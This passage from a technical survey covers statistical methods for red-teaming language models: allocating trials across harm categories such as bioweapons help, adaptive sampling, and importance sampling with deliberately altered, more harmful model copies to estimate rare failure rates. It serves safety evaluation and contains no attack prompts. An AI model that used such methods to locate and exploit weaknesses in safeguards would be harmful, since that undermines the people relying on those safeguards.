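Singh (2026), in *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences*, states this efficiency-loss formula for two classes, but it holds for any number of them. The ratio equals 1 only when every share is optimal. Because a_h is in the denominator, giving a category too few trials is much more damaging than giving it too many.

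For total expected harm, the best shares are 6.9%, 17.6%, 16.7% and 58.8%. An even split makes every a_h equal to 0.25, and the ratio is

(0.069² + 0.176² + 0.167² + 0.588²) / 0.25 ≈ 1.6.

The unweighted Neyman allocation gives bioweapons a share of only 0.0665%, so that category contributes 0.588² / 0.000665, or about 520, while the other three add less than 2.

| Allocation | Trials (harassment, fraud, cyberattack, bioweapons) | Variance ratio, overall failure rate | Variance ratio, total expected harm |
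|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman, unweighted | 7,819 / 1,985 / 189 / 7 | 1 | 520 |
| Proportional to exposure | 6,000 / 3,000 / 900 / 100 | 1.15 | 35 |
| Equal | 2,500 / 2,500 / 2,500 / 2,500 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Neyman, severity-weighted | 691 / 1,755 / 1,673 / 5,880 | 9.1 | 1 |
| Proportional to exposure × severity | 53 / 266 / 799 / 8,881 | 116 | 2.8 |

*A ratio of 1 is the smallest variance possible with 10,000 trials. Rounding means that some rows do not add up exactly.*

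The choice of target matters far more here than the choice between Neyman and proportional allocation. The best allocation for the overall failure rate is the worst in the table for expected harm. Only equal allocation stays within a factor of three on both.

Equal allocation does well on expected harm because the severity weights rise as exposure and failure rates fall. Without severity, the largest of the four products w_h × σ_h is almost 1,200 times the smallest. With severity, it is about 8.5 times the smallest, and equal allocation would be optimal if all four products were equal. Singh found the same effect in a forecasting problem with a rare and a common class. Giving the rare class extra weight to offset its rarity moves the best allocation from proportional to equal, provided that the unweighted errors vary equally in both classes. Singh then trained models to predict the start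 of share-price surges. Balanced training samples did better than proportional ones, as predicted, but the advantage did not grow with rarity, as it should have under the theory. The result therefore only weakly supports the formula, which concerns the precision of an estimate rather than the quality of a trained model.

The factor of 520 is an average over many imagined repetitions, and a typical repetition looks different. With seven bioweapons trials, the team sees no bioweapons failure 99.93% of the time, so bioweapons add nothing to its estimate of expected harm. In the remaining 0.07% of cases, one failure adds about 14 to the estimate, though the true expected harm is 0.073. A team that calculated its standard error from its own results would almost never notice the problem, because seven safe responses out of seven give a measured variance of zero.

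Even the best allocation has a standard error of 0.017, which is 23% of the true total. There is a 56% chance that none of the 5,880 bioweapons trials produces a failure, and each failure raises the estimate by 0.017.

### Tests on language models

Two recent studies compare these allocations on language models, but both measure wrong answers to exam questions rather than harmful behaviour. Both use question sets with known answers, so the researchers could simulate many small samples and see how far each estimate was from the true value.

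Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 questions by the model's stated confidence. With 200 human-checked answers, the typical error in the model's estimated accuracy was 4.56 percentage points with equal allocation, 2.46 with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. Most answers fell into one or two confidence groups, so equal allocation used much of the budget on groups that hardly affected the overall estimate. Knowing the true standard deviations reduced the error by only 2% compared with proportional allocation.

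In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a smaller model to predict which questions a larger one would find hard. They grouped the questions by how much the smaller model's answers varied and used those answers to estimate each group's standard deviation. The table shows each allocation's mean squared error as a percentage of the error from simple random sampling, averaged over five budgets.

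| Allocation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Proportional | 91.4% |
| Equal | 90.9% |
| Neyman with guessed standard deviations | 83.7% |
| Neyman with true standard deviations | 82.8% |

Guessed standard deviations seem to work almost as well as the true ones, but differences of a few points mean little here. With 100 labels, the guessed version scored 80.7% and the true version 85.7%, though in theory the guessed version can beat the true one only through rounding and simulation noise. Liu and colleagues also add 0.75 to every guessed standard deviation, which can itself be at most 0.5, and this pulls the allocation strongly towards the proportional one. They chose 0.75 by experiment, and found that results were about as good with any addition between 0.5 and 1 but got worse with larger ones.

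The formula predicts gains this small for exam questions. Between failure rates of 10% and 90%, the standard deviation only varies from 0.3 to 0.5, so Neyman and proportional allocation can't differ much. In the red-teaming example, it varies by a factor of about 20. Neither study weighted errors by severity, so only the arithmetic supports the much larger gains for expected harm.

### Where the rule does not apply

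Neyman allocation minimises the error of one weighted total, but a safety report normally gives a separate figure for each category, and the rule may leave some of those figures worthless. With 189 trials, the team would see no cyberattack failure 83% of the time. *FailureScope* (2026), a method for diagnosing language models' weaknesses, needs a failure rate for each of 25 clusters of tasks. At budgets of 100 tasks or more, equal allocation did slightly better than proportional allocation because it didn't under-sample the small clusters.

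Guaranteeing each category a minimum number of trials reduces this problem with little loss of precision. Suppose the team in the example wants to estimate the overall failure rate, but guarantees every category 500 trials and divides the rest by Neyman's rule. The variance of the overall rate rises by only 8%, while the variance for expected harm falls from 520 times the optimum to about 8 times. Neyman similarly warned against dropping strata in a survey of Polish workers' families. If workers made up 60% of the people in one stratum and 5% in another, sampling both equally heavily would be unreasonable, but dropping the second could also be a mistake because it might contain as many workers in total, living in very different family conditions.

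The rule isn't designed for finding failures either. With the unweighted version, the team finds at least one failure in an average of 2.17 of the four categories, compared with 3.14 for an even split. The severity-weighted version raises the average to 3.26, close to the maximum of 3.41, but only because the most severe category in this example also has the rarest failures. Neither version helps the team decide which prompts to try within a category.

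Checking a limit can also require a different allocation. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) studies how to decide whether an update has made a model more or less accurate. An AI judge assesses every prompt, and people check some of them, one at a time, until the evidence is conclusive. Neyman allocation rarely selects prompts on which the judge is confident. If the judge is wrong on one of them, that result counts heavily, because the estimate divides it by the small probability of selecting the prompt. The test has to allow for such errors, so evidence builds up slowly even if none appear. In the paper's experiments, Neyman allocation needed more human labels as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. The paper's own method selects each prompt with a probability at least proportional to how far the true result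 could fall below the judge's prediction.

The most serious difficulty with the rule is that it depends on the failure rates the team is trying to measure. Rough guesses are often good enough, because the rates enter the formula through a square root. If the team's guess for bioweapons help is ten times too low, the category gets 3,110 trials instead of 5,880, and the variance for expected harm rises by 36%. A guess ten times too high raises the variance by about as much. The rule is more sensitive to severity, which is a matter of judgement and enters the formula without a square root. Setting the bioweapons severity at 1,000 when the right value is 10,000 would roughly triple the variance.

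Neyman warned that a wrong adjustment can be worse than none, and advised proportional sampling when the standard deviations are unknown or when nobody yet knows what the survey will be used for. That advice suits a team estimating the overall failure rate. For expected harm, the equivalent cautious choice is to make trials proportional to exposure times severity (w_h × s_h), which also requires no failure rates. This allocation comes from applying Hoeffding's inequality to expected harm. In the example, its variance is 2.8 times the smallest possible, compared with 35 times for trials proportional to exposure alone (w_h).

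Guessing a failure rate of zero is far more damaging than guessing one that is ten times too low. A guess of zero makes σ_h zero, so the category gets no trials and no later result can correct the mistake. A team could easily make this error by relying on a small earlier test, since 100 bioweapons trials would show no failures 99% of the time.

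## Learning failure rates while the budget is being spent

The obvious way to get the failure rates that Neyman allocation needs is to spend part of the budget on a pilot, a small first round with the same number of trials in every category. The team works out each category's standard deviation from the results and uses the formula to divide the remaining trials. Statisticians call this a two-stage plug-in rule. It works well if every category produces a few failures in the pilot, but that seldom happens when harms are rare.

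### When the pilot finds no failures

A category with no failures in the pilot gets no further trials, because its measured standard deviation is zero. The table shows how often this would happen in the four-category example.

| Harm category | No failures in 100 trials | No failures in 500 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.7% | under 0.1% |
| Fraud | 37% | 0.7% |
| Cyberattack help | 90% | 61% |
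| Bioweapons help | 99% | 95% |

If each of the four categories gets 100 pilot trials, there is a 99.9% chance that at least one category shows no failures. In about a third of pilots, only harassment produces any failures, so it gets all 9,600 remaining trials.

In a typical pilot, the team would find four harassment failures, one fraud failure and no others. It would then estimate the expected harm from cyberattack and bioweapons help as zero, leaving out 0.019 of a true total of 0.073. The estimate's standard error would again not reflect the omission.

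The rule also goes wrong in the 1% of pilots that find a bioweapons failure. One failure in 100 trials gives a measured rate of 1%, which is 100 times the true rate. The severity-weighted formula then allocates about 95% of the budget to bioweapons help.

Jourdain and Etoré (2007), in *Adaptive optimal allocation in stratified sampling methods*, use pilot results in the final estimate as well as for planning, and keep updating the allocation as results come in. They prove that, for very large samples, the allocation converges to Neyman's and the estimate becomes as precise as if the variances had been known from the start. But with a single pilot and rare failures, reusing the pilot biases the estimate downwards. If the pilot finds no bioweapons failure, the estimate stays at zero. If it finds one, some 9,400 further trials dilute the measured rate to about 0.02%. Averaged over both cases,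 the estimate is about one-fiftieth of the true rate.

A bigger pilot doesn't solve the problem for the rarest harms. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bioweapons failure, the team would need about 30,000 pilot trials, three times its budget. Estimating rates that low requires other methods, such as importance sampling.

### Minimum quotas and smoothed estimates

The simplest protection is to give every category a minimum number of trials, even if the formula assigns fewer. One earlier algorithm, GAFS-WL, sets the minimum at about √n, which is 100 trials for a budget of 10,000. Carpentier and Munos, in *Finite-Time Analysis of Stratified Sampling for Monte Carlo*, point out that on some problems GAFS-WL's error stays a fixed percentage above the ideal, however large the budget. A minimum limits the damage from a bad variance estimate but doesn't improve the estimate much. Even with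 500 trials, the bioweapons help category would show no failures 95% of the time.

The best length for a pilot is hard to set in advance because it depends on how unequal the categories are, which the team doesn't know yet. *Adaptive Strategy for Stratified Monte Carlo Sampling* (Carpentier, Munos and Antos, 2015) compares pilots of about n^(2/3) and n / log n trials, where n is the total number of trials. For a budget of 10,000, these are roughly 460 and 1,090 trials. The shorter pilot gives a better guarantee over all possible problems, while the longer one does better on any particular problem once the budget is large enough.

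Smoothing changes the estimate itself. The team might add half a failure and half a non-failure to each category's results, so that no failures in 100 trials gives a rate of 0.5/101, or about 0.5%. After the typical pilot, the severity-weighted allocation is then 152, 446, 776 and 8,626 trials. The variance for expected harm is 1.8 times the minimum, slightly worse than the 1.6 for an even split. For the overall failure rate, smoothing brings the variance within 2% of the minimum. In either case, the pilot contributes nothing to the bioweapons share. The added half failure makes that category's estimated rate 50 times the true rate, and a different constant would produce a different share.

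### Upper confidence bounds

Another approach is to treat each category as if it were as variable as the evidence plausibly allows. Carpentier and Munos's algorithm, MC-UCB, starts with two trials in every category. It then gives each new trial to the category with the largest value of

(w_h / n_h) × (σ̂_h + 2β / √n_h),

where σ̂_h is the measured standard deviation and β sets the level of caution. The second term in the brackets is a safety margin that shrinks as trials accumulate. A category with no failures still has a positive score, so it keeps receiving trials until the margin is small.

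For outcomes between 0 and 1, Carpentier and colleagues suggest setting β at √(5 log n), which is about 6.8 for 10,000 trials. This is so cautious that the margin is still 1.36 after 100 trials, although the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 0.5. The margin is therefore larger than the measured standard deviations for most of the budget, and the allocation depends mainly on the weights. Using the true standard deviations instead of the measured ones, the algorithm gives the four categories about 5,890, 2,810, 1,060 and 235 trials. The variance of the overall failure rate is then 18% above the minimum, about the same as with proportional allocation. With severity included, the allocation is about 270, 780, 1,520 and 7,430, and the variance for expected harm is 22% above the minimum. In this example, MC-UCB performs well even though it learns little about the rare categories.

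Theorists judge such rules by their regret, which here means the variance under the rule's allocation minus the variance under the ideal one. The ideal variance itself shrinks as 1/n, so what matters is whether regret shrinks faster. Ignoring logarithms, Carpentier and colleagues prove two bounds for MC-UCB:

- Regret falls at least as fast as 1/n^(3/2). Quadrupling the budget halves it as a fraction of the ideal variance. But the constant grows steeply as the smallest ideal share shrinks, and the ideal bioweapons share for the overall failure rate is under 0.07%.
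- Regret falls at least as fast as K^(1/3) / n^(4/3), where K is the number of categories. This holds however small the shares are, but halving the relative excess takes eight times the budget.

Carpentier and Munos (2012), in *Minimax Number of Strata for Online Stratified Sampling given Noisy Samples*, show that no rule can guarantee a rate much better than the second bound on every problem. They also describe how splitting categories more finely lowers the ideal variance but leaves more standard deviations to learn from the same budget. At 10,000 trials, the constants in both bounds are too large for either to guarantee anything useful for the example.

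*Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (Yu, Zhai and Sra, 2019) proves a much faster rate, k log n / n² for k categories, both for a rule based on upper confidence bounds and for a simple pilot that takes a fixed fraction of the budget. The analysis assumes that every category's variance stays above some fixed floor. This assumption matters a great deal when failures are rare, though the paper considers it harmless because any fixed data set has such a floor. Suppose the pilot takes 20% of the budget, or 5% for each of the four categories. For estimating the overall failure rate, the ideal shares for cyberattack and bioweapons help are below 5%, so the pilot over-samples them, and the resulting 8% excess in variance remains however large the budget is.

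A team also can't tell from regret when it can stop testing. *Approximate Function Evaluation via Multi-Armed Bandits* (Baharav, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of software testers who want to be 98% sure that they have estimated a program's reliability to within 1%. The paper's algorithm tests in rounds that double in size and stops when its error bound reaches the target. In the red-teaming example, estimating the overall failure rate to that standard would take about 1,200 trials under the ideal allocation.

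### How TS-Neyman works

TS-Neyman replaces the fixed safety margin with random draws. The "TS" stands for Thompson sampling, a method that draws a plausible value for each unknown quantity and acts as if the draws were correct. Testers also use Thompson sampling to search for failures, but TS-Neyman uses it to get a precise estimate.

The algorithm builds on the earlier rule for allocating whole trials one at a time. With N_h as the size of category h, that rule gives each trial to the category with the largest value of

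N_h² × σ_h² / [n_h × (n_h + 1)].

TS-Neyman uses the same index with uncertain variances:

1. Run at least two trials in every category.
2. For each category, form a probability distribution over its variance, based on the results so far and a starting guess.
3. Draw one variance at random from each distribution.
4. Calculate the index for each category from its drawn variance.
5. Run one trial in the category with the largest index, update that category's distribution, and return to step 3.

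The starting guess has two parts, a variance s₀² and a weight ν₀ that says how many observations the guess is worth. The drawn variance is

[ν₀ × s₀² + (n_h − 1) × (measured variance)] / Z,

where Z is a random number from a chi-square distribution with ν₀ + n_h − 1 degrees of freedom, so its average is ν₀ + n_h − 1. If a category has shown no failures, the measured variance is zero, but ν₀ × s₀² keeps the draw positive.

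With ν₀ = 2 and s₀² = 0.25, one of the settings Morikawa and colleagues tried, the drawn variance is usually near 0.5/101, or 0.005, after 100 bioweapons trials without a failure. A plug-in rule would calculate an index of zero and abandon the category. With severity weights included, TS-Neyman gives bioweapons help the largest index of the four categories, so the next trial goes there. As more trials pass without a failure, the draws shrink and the bioweapons index falls to the level of the others. If no bioweapons failure appears, the category ends up with about 5,600 of the 10,000 trials, close to the ideal 5,880. The match is partly luck, because without any failures the drawn variance depends only on the starting guess and the number of trials.

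Morikawa and colleagues prove that the allocation converges to Neyman's as the budget grows, if every category has some variance. While a category gets no trials, its distribution of draws stays the same, but the indices of the others keep falling as their trials accumulate, so the neglected category eventually has the largest index and gets trials again. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, so how well the method works with a limited budget has to be tested by experiment.

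### Experiments with TS-Neyman

In the test closest to red-teaming, Morikawa and colleagues used an artificial population of 100,000 items in five groups. The largest group has 50,000 items and a 2% error rate. The others have 30,000 items with a 5% error rate, 15,000 with 10%, 4,000 with 20% and 1,000 with 35%. They estimated the overall error rate with budgets from 100 to 2,000 labels and compared each method's mean squared error with that of the ideal Neyman allocation.

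They also tested the methods on a real classifier of online comments, using comments with known correct labels. They divided the comments into five equal groups by the classifier's confidence. Its error rate was 31.2% in the least confident group and 2.1% in the most confident. The table gives the range of results over the six budgets.

| Method | Artificial population | Comment classifier |
|---|---|---|
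| Plug-in greedy | 4.7–78.8 | 1.8–33.6 |
| Two-stage plug-in | 3.8–37.9 | 1.3–15.7 |
| Equal allocation | 1.36–1.49 | 1.01–1.21 |
| Projected gradient | 1.17–1.32 | 0.97–1.11 |
| TS-Neyman | 0.99–1.14 | 0.90–1.08 |

*Mean squared error as a multiple of the error under ideal Neyman allocation.*

Plug-in greedy treats the measured variances as the true ones and gives each trial to the group with the largest index. The projected-gradient method adjusts the allocation gradually and guarantees every group some chance of being chosen.

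The plug-in methods did worse relative to the ideal allocation as the budget grew. For the comment classifier, plug-in greedy had 1.8 times the ideal error with 100 labels and 33.6 times with 2,000. The ideal error falls about twentyfold over that range, so the extra labels hardly reduced plug-in greedy's error. With 2,000 labels, it assigned an average of 1,506 to the least confident group, compared with 695 for TS-Neyman and an ideal of 703.

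The trap is much less serious for continuous measurements, which are almost never identical. In a separate test on continuous data, plug-in greedy had 1.7 to 3.0 times the ideal error after a pilot of two observations per group. With five observations per group, its error was within 2% of the ideal. Yes-or-no results are harder because every trial in a pilot can easily give the same result. If a group has a 2% error rate, two trials will both show no error 96% of the time.

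Equal allocation is a safe fallback because it needs no pilot and its error was at most 49% above the ideal in these two tests. TS-Neyman did better, but its advantage over the projected-gradient method on the comment classifier is small enough to be due to chance. Each ratio comes from 500 simulated repetitions and has random variation of around 9%, which also explains how a method can appear to beat the ideal.

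These experiments provide little evidence about rare harms. The lowest error rate was about 2%, which is 20 times the rate for cyberattack help in the red-teaming example and 200 times the rate for bioweapons help. In the artificial population, the group with the lowest error rate was also the largest, whereas the most dangerous kinds of misuse are uncommon and also have low error rates. Morikawa and colleagues add that very small pilots, delayed results and testing in batches could affect the early allocation. Delays and batches are normal when specialists judge the responses. The researchers also recommend combining the method with minimum quotas.

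### Deciding which prompts to repeat

Within a category, the team also has to decide how often to repeat each prompt, because the same prompt can produce a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to do this when the goal is to count the prompts whose pass rate exceeds a threshold. On a safety test, a pass is a refusal.

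The method gives every prompt a probability distribution over its pass rate and updates it after each response. A prompt with probability γ of being below the threshold adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the number of prompts below the threshold. This contribution is largest when the team can't tell which side of the threshold the prompt is on, and near zero when they are almost certain. The greedy version always repeats the prompt expected to reduce this variance the most. Greedy selection is safer here than in the plug-in rule because the starting distribution never treats an unseen outcome as impossible.

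On two benchmarks for AI agents, one with 15 simulated household tasks and one with 27 web-search questions, the greedy version needed 43% to 44% fewer responses than repeating every prompt equally often. In a comparison of two chatbots, it needed less than half as many. Thompson sampling was slightly less efficient than the greedy version.

On the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the adaptive method had no clear advantage when Kher and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with a threshold of 95%. The model refused most of the requests more often than that. Starting from a uniform distribution, a team needs 58 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a prompt's refusal rate is above 95%. Most prompts therefore needed many responses, and the method spread its responses almost as evenly as equal repetition did. With a threshold of 80%, 13 refusals in a row are enough. At thresholds of 80% or lower,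 the method could settle the easy prompts quickly and concentrate on the doubtful ones, so it needed 54% to 84% fewer responses.

Safety requirements are usually close to the high threshold. If a developer requires a model to refuse nearly every prompt nearly every time, there are few easy cases to set aside, so adaptive testing saves little. Repeating the requests was still informative. Kher and colleagues estimated a 90% probability that the model refused at least one of the 100 harmful requests less than 2% of the time, a weakness that a high average refusal rate would have hidden.

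Adaptive testing also complicates comparisons between models. If a team adapts its testing to each model separately, the two models receive different mixtures of prompts, which may account for part of any measured difference. Kher and colleagues avoid this by choosing each prompt for its combined value across both models and running it on both. In a simulation with a budget of one response for every two prompts, this method identified the better model 84% of the time, compared with 73% for equal repetition.

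## Importance sampling and other methods for rare failures

The severity-weighted allocation gives bioweapons help 5,880 of the 10,000 trials, and there is still a 56% chance that none of them produces a failure. Moving more of the budget into the category hardly helps, since even all 10,000 trials would leave a 37% chance of seeing no failures. To measure a rate this low, the team has to change how it samples within the category so that each trial provides more information.

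### How importance sampling works

Importance sampling draws trials from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure a small weight to correct for this. As before, let x stand for everything that can vary in a trial and u(x) for its probability under ordinary sampling. When a language model answers one fixed request, x is the response. Let f(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure rate is then

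p = Σ f(x) × u(x),

where the sum runs over every possible x. Multiplying and dividing by a second distribution q(x), called the proposal, changes nothing:

p = Σ q(x) × [f(x) × u(x) / q(x)].

The right-hand side is the average of the bracket when x comes from q. To estimate it, the team draws n trials from the proposal, gives each failure a weight of u(x) / q(x) and every other trial a weight of zero, and divides the total by n. If the proposal makes a harmful response 1,000 times as likely as it really is, that response counts as a thousandth of a failure.

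This estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original can. Its precision depends on the variance of a single weighted trial, which is

Σ f(x) × u(x)² / q(x) − p².

The proposal with the smallest variance, q(x) = f(x) × u(x) / p, draws only failures, each in proportion to its ordinary probability, as Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) explain in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. Every weight then equals p, so the variance is zero and one trial gives the exact answer. Nobody can use this proposal, because it requires knowing p and every failure, but an approximation can still save many trials.

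Suppose bioweapons failures come in two kinds. Kind A has a probability of 0.00008 per trial and kind B has 0.00002, so the true rate is 0.0001. The team finds a proposal that produces kind A in 40% of trials and kind B in 10%. The weights are 0.00008 / 0.4 and 0.00002 / 0.1, both 0.0002. Half the trials fail, so the estimate averages 0.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0001, the true rate. The variance of one trial is 0.5 × 0.0002² − 0.0001², or 10⁻⁸, compared with about 10⁻⁴ for ordinary sampling. A hundred trials give a standard error of 10% of the true rate, which ordinary sampling would need a million trials to match.

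### How a proposal can mislead

Now suppose that the proposal produces kind A half the time and never produces kind B. The estimate converges to 0.00008, which is 20% too low, and nothing in the results reveals the error. The measured standard error is even smaller than with the good proposal.

As a precaution, the team can take one trial in ten from the original model and calculate the weights from the resulting mixture. Kind B failures can then appear in the sample, so the estimate is right on average. But they appear only twice in a million trials on average, each with a weight of 10. In a run of 1,000 trials, the team will almost certainly see none and report 0.00008 as before. About one run in 500 will include a kind B failure, and its estimate will be about 100 times the true rate.

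| Source of the trials | Kind A | Kind B | Typical estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.008% | 0.002% | 0 | 316 |
| Proposal covering both kinds | 40% | 10% | 100 | 3.2 |
| Proposal that misses kind B | 50% | 0% | 80 | 2.5 |
| The same, with a tenth of trials from the original | 45% | 0.0002% | 80 | 447 |

*Estimates and standard errors are failures per million, from 1,000 trials. The true rate is 100 per million.*

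Testers often check the weights by calculating an effective sample size, which is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. It is low when a few large weights dominate. In the third row of the table, all the failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size is as high as possible, but this check can't detect a kind of failure that never appeared.

Delecki and colleagues saw this happen in a simulation of a pendulum that a controller tries to keep upright. The pendulum can fall left or right, and the true failure rate is about 2 in 100,000. The cross-entropy method, a standard way to fit a proposal, learned to push the pendulum in only one direction. Over ten runs of 50,000 samples, it underestimated the failure rate by 54% on average. The results varied by only about five percentage points between runs, so a tester who repeated the experiment would have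 kept getting about the same wrong answer. The researchers' own method, which adapts its pushes to the pendulum's current position, found both kinds of fall and underestimated the failure rate by 4%.

A language model writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of the response is the product of the token probabilities. The weight is therefore also a product, so small mismatches between the model and the proposal accumulate, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. If the model gave each token of a 200-token answer 1.05 times the probability that the proposal did, the weight of that answer would be 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

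### An altered model as the proposal

For a language model, a natural proposal distribution is a version of the same model that misbehaves more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The test used 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set with its own automated judge, and added no jailbreaks.

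They first showed that rare failures exist. When each model gave its single most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully and Phi-4 answered 1.0%. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Phi-4 to 27%. Qwen2.5-7B matched Llama on the single-answer test but failed on only 64% of the requests after 10,000 samples.

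For each target model, the researchers built a family of altered copies that give harmful answers more readily, each blended with the original to a different degree. Stronger alteration produces more failures, but they are less like the original model's failures, so the weights vary more. The researchers used a tenth of the requests to choose the version that best balanced the two, then used it as the proposal for all the requests. With 1,000 samples per request, most estimates agreed closely with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Angell and colleagues report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000.

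The evidence is weakest for the lowest failure rates. When a request's true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples used as the reference contain one failure on average. 37% of such requests would have no failures in the reference, and the comparison excludes them. Importance sampling also does not correct the judge's errors.

Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events and checked them more carefully. They note that Angell's method needs examples of the failure to build its proposal, and these may be hard to get when failures are very rare. Their own method trains an altered copy without any examples. It follows a signal that rises as an output gets closer to the event, and it limits the alteration whenever the effective sample size falls. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, it was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation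 spent on training. The most extreme estimates were rough. With 128 samples, 95% of estimates fell within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The 800-fold figure comes from models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, and from events defined by particular tokens appearing in the output, which a program can check exactly. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would measure harmful advice from a large model.

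### Copying the promising answers

A team can also leave the model unchanged and spend more of its effort on answers that seem to be heading towards failure. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, borrowed a method for this from molecular simulation.

Suppose the model starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. After a few tokens, the method pauses generation and sorts the answers into 95 that look harmless and five that look risky. It discards some of the harmless-looking answers and copies the risky ones until each group has 50. It also resets the weights so that each group's total stays the same. Each harmless-looking answer now weighs 0.95 / 50 = 0.019, and each risky one weighs 0.05 / 50 = 0.001. The model continues all 100 answers, and the method repeats the step at several later points. The estimated failure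 rate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure.

The estimate is right on average however the method sorts the answers, but bad sorting makes it imprecise. The gain over ordinary sampling is

p(1 − p) / σ²,

where σ² is the method's variance per sample. In a test with a very small story-writing model and a failure rate of about 1 in 80,000, the best way of sorting gave a gain of 2.2. It used the model's internal activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) for the early steps and a toxicity score for the later ones. Sorting by the toxicity score alone gave 0.38, and random sorting gave 0.18, so both were worse than ordinary sampling. The same formula gives about 0.6 for Angell's importance sampler in this test.

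Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples per run. The table shows average estimates over five runs.

| Category | Reference rate | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

The weighted ensemble came closer in all three categories, but ordinary sampling would have done about as well in the first two. There, the ensemble's estimates varied between runs by 0.52 and 0.76 percentage points, while 1,024 ordinary samples for a request with those failure rates would vary by about 0.50 and 0.60. For illegal goods, where failures are ten times rarer, the ensemble varied by 0.07 points, compared with an expected 0.16 for ordinary sampling. Five runs are too few to measure the gain precisely, but the pattern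 makes sense because ordinary sampling already works well at failure rates of a few percent.

The importance sampler's poor performance is harder to reconcile with the 10- to 20-fold savings that Angell and colleagues measured. They did find larger gains for rarer behaviours, and researchers who test a rival method also have less reason to tune it well. A team that plans its budget around a twentyfold gain still takes a risk until it has measured the gain on its own model.

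The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes after the test, which matters because developers often revise their policies. In another story-writing experiment, the researchers lowered the toxicity threshold for failure, which raised the true rate from 0.004% to 0.029%, and then reused the old samples. The importance sampler's new estimate was 58% too low because its proposal had concentrated on the original, narrower kind of failure. The ensemble versions guided by internal activations stayed within about 2% of the true rate.

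### Rare answers and rare requests

Angell's method and the weighted ensemble both estimate how often a model fails on one fixed request, but a category's failure rate is an average over many requests. A rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean that every request fails once in 10,000 attempts, or that one request in 10,000 fails every time. In the second case, sampling the answers to any one request more efficiently doesn't help, and the team has to find the rare request.

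Let g be the failure rate of a single request, which varies from one request to the next. If each trial draws a new request and one answer, the variance of a trial splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of g(1 − g) + variance of g.

Better sampling of answers reduces only the first part. Suppose one bioweapons request in 2,000 fails 20% of the time and the rest never fail. The category's failure rate is 0.0001, as in the example, but the variance of g is 0.00002, a fifth of the total. Even a perfect estimate of g for every request drawn would therefore reduce the variance at most fivefold. A twentyfold reduction is possible only if the requests behind a typical failure fail no more than about 5% of the time.

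Real requests differ a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and the estimated failure rates often shifted by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's failure rate on one request about spreading xenophobia was about one in a million, but it was 19% on the most harmful of the 25 rewordings. Although that rewording was picked because it was the worst, the gap shows that a precise estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the failure rate for another.

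Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token on inputs drawn at random from eight artificial distributions. The model always chose its most likely token, and the true probabilities lay between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could use 65,536 model calls, while the reference values came from about 4.3 billion. Importance sampling over inputs generally beat methods that extrapolated from the model's activations, and both beat ordinary sampling. However, importance sampling fails if the search never finds an input that triggers the behaviour. The models tested were also very small, with only one to four layers.

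Splitting reaches rare inputs in stages, expressing a small probability as a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-million event might require passing six thresholds in turn, where a tenth of the samples that reach each threshold pass it. With 1,000 samples per stage, about 100 pass, and the method makes varied copies of them to start the next stage.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied splitting to the same small models and probabilities as Wu and Hilton. Their method varies the activations instead of the text, and the score at each stage measures how close the model is to choosing the target token. Importance sampling over inputs often found nothing and returned an estimate of zero, a problem their method avoided. It was more accurate than the best older method when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally.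 When underestimates counted far more, an extrapolation method that tends to overestimate did better. A safety team might well prefer to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified limits, partly because some of the activations the method reaches may not correspond to any real text.

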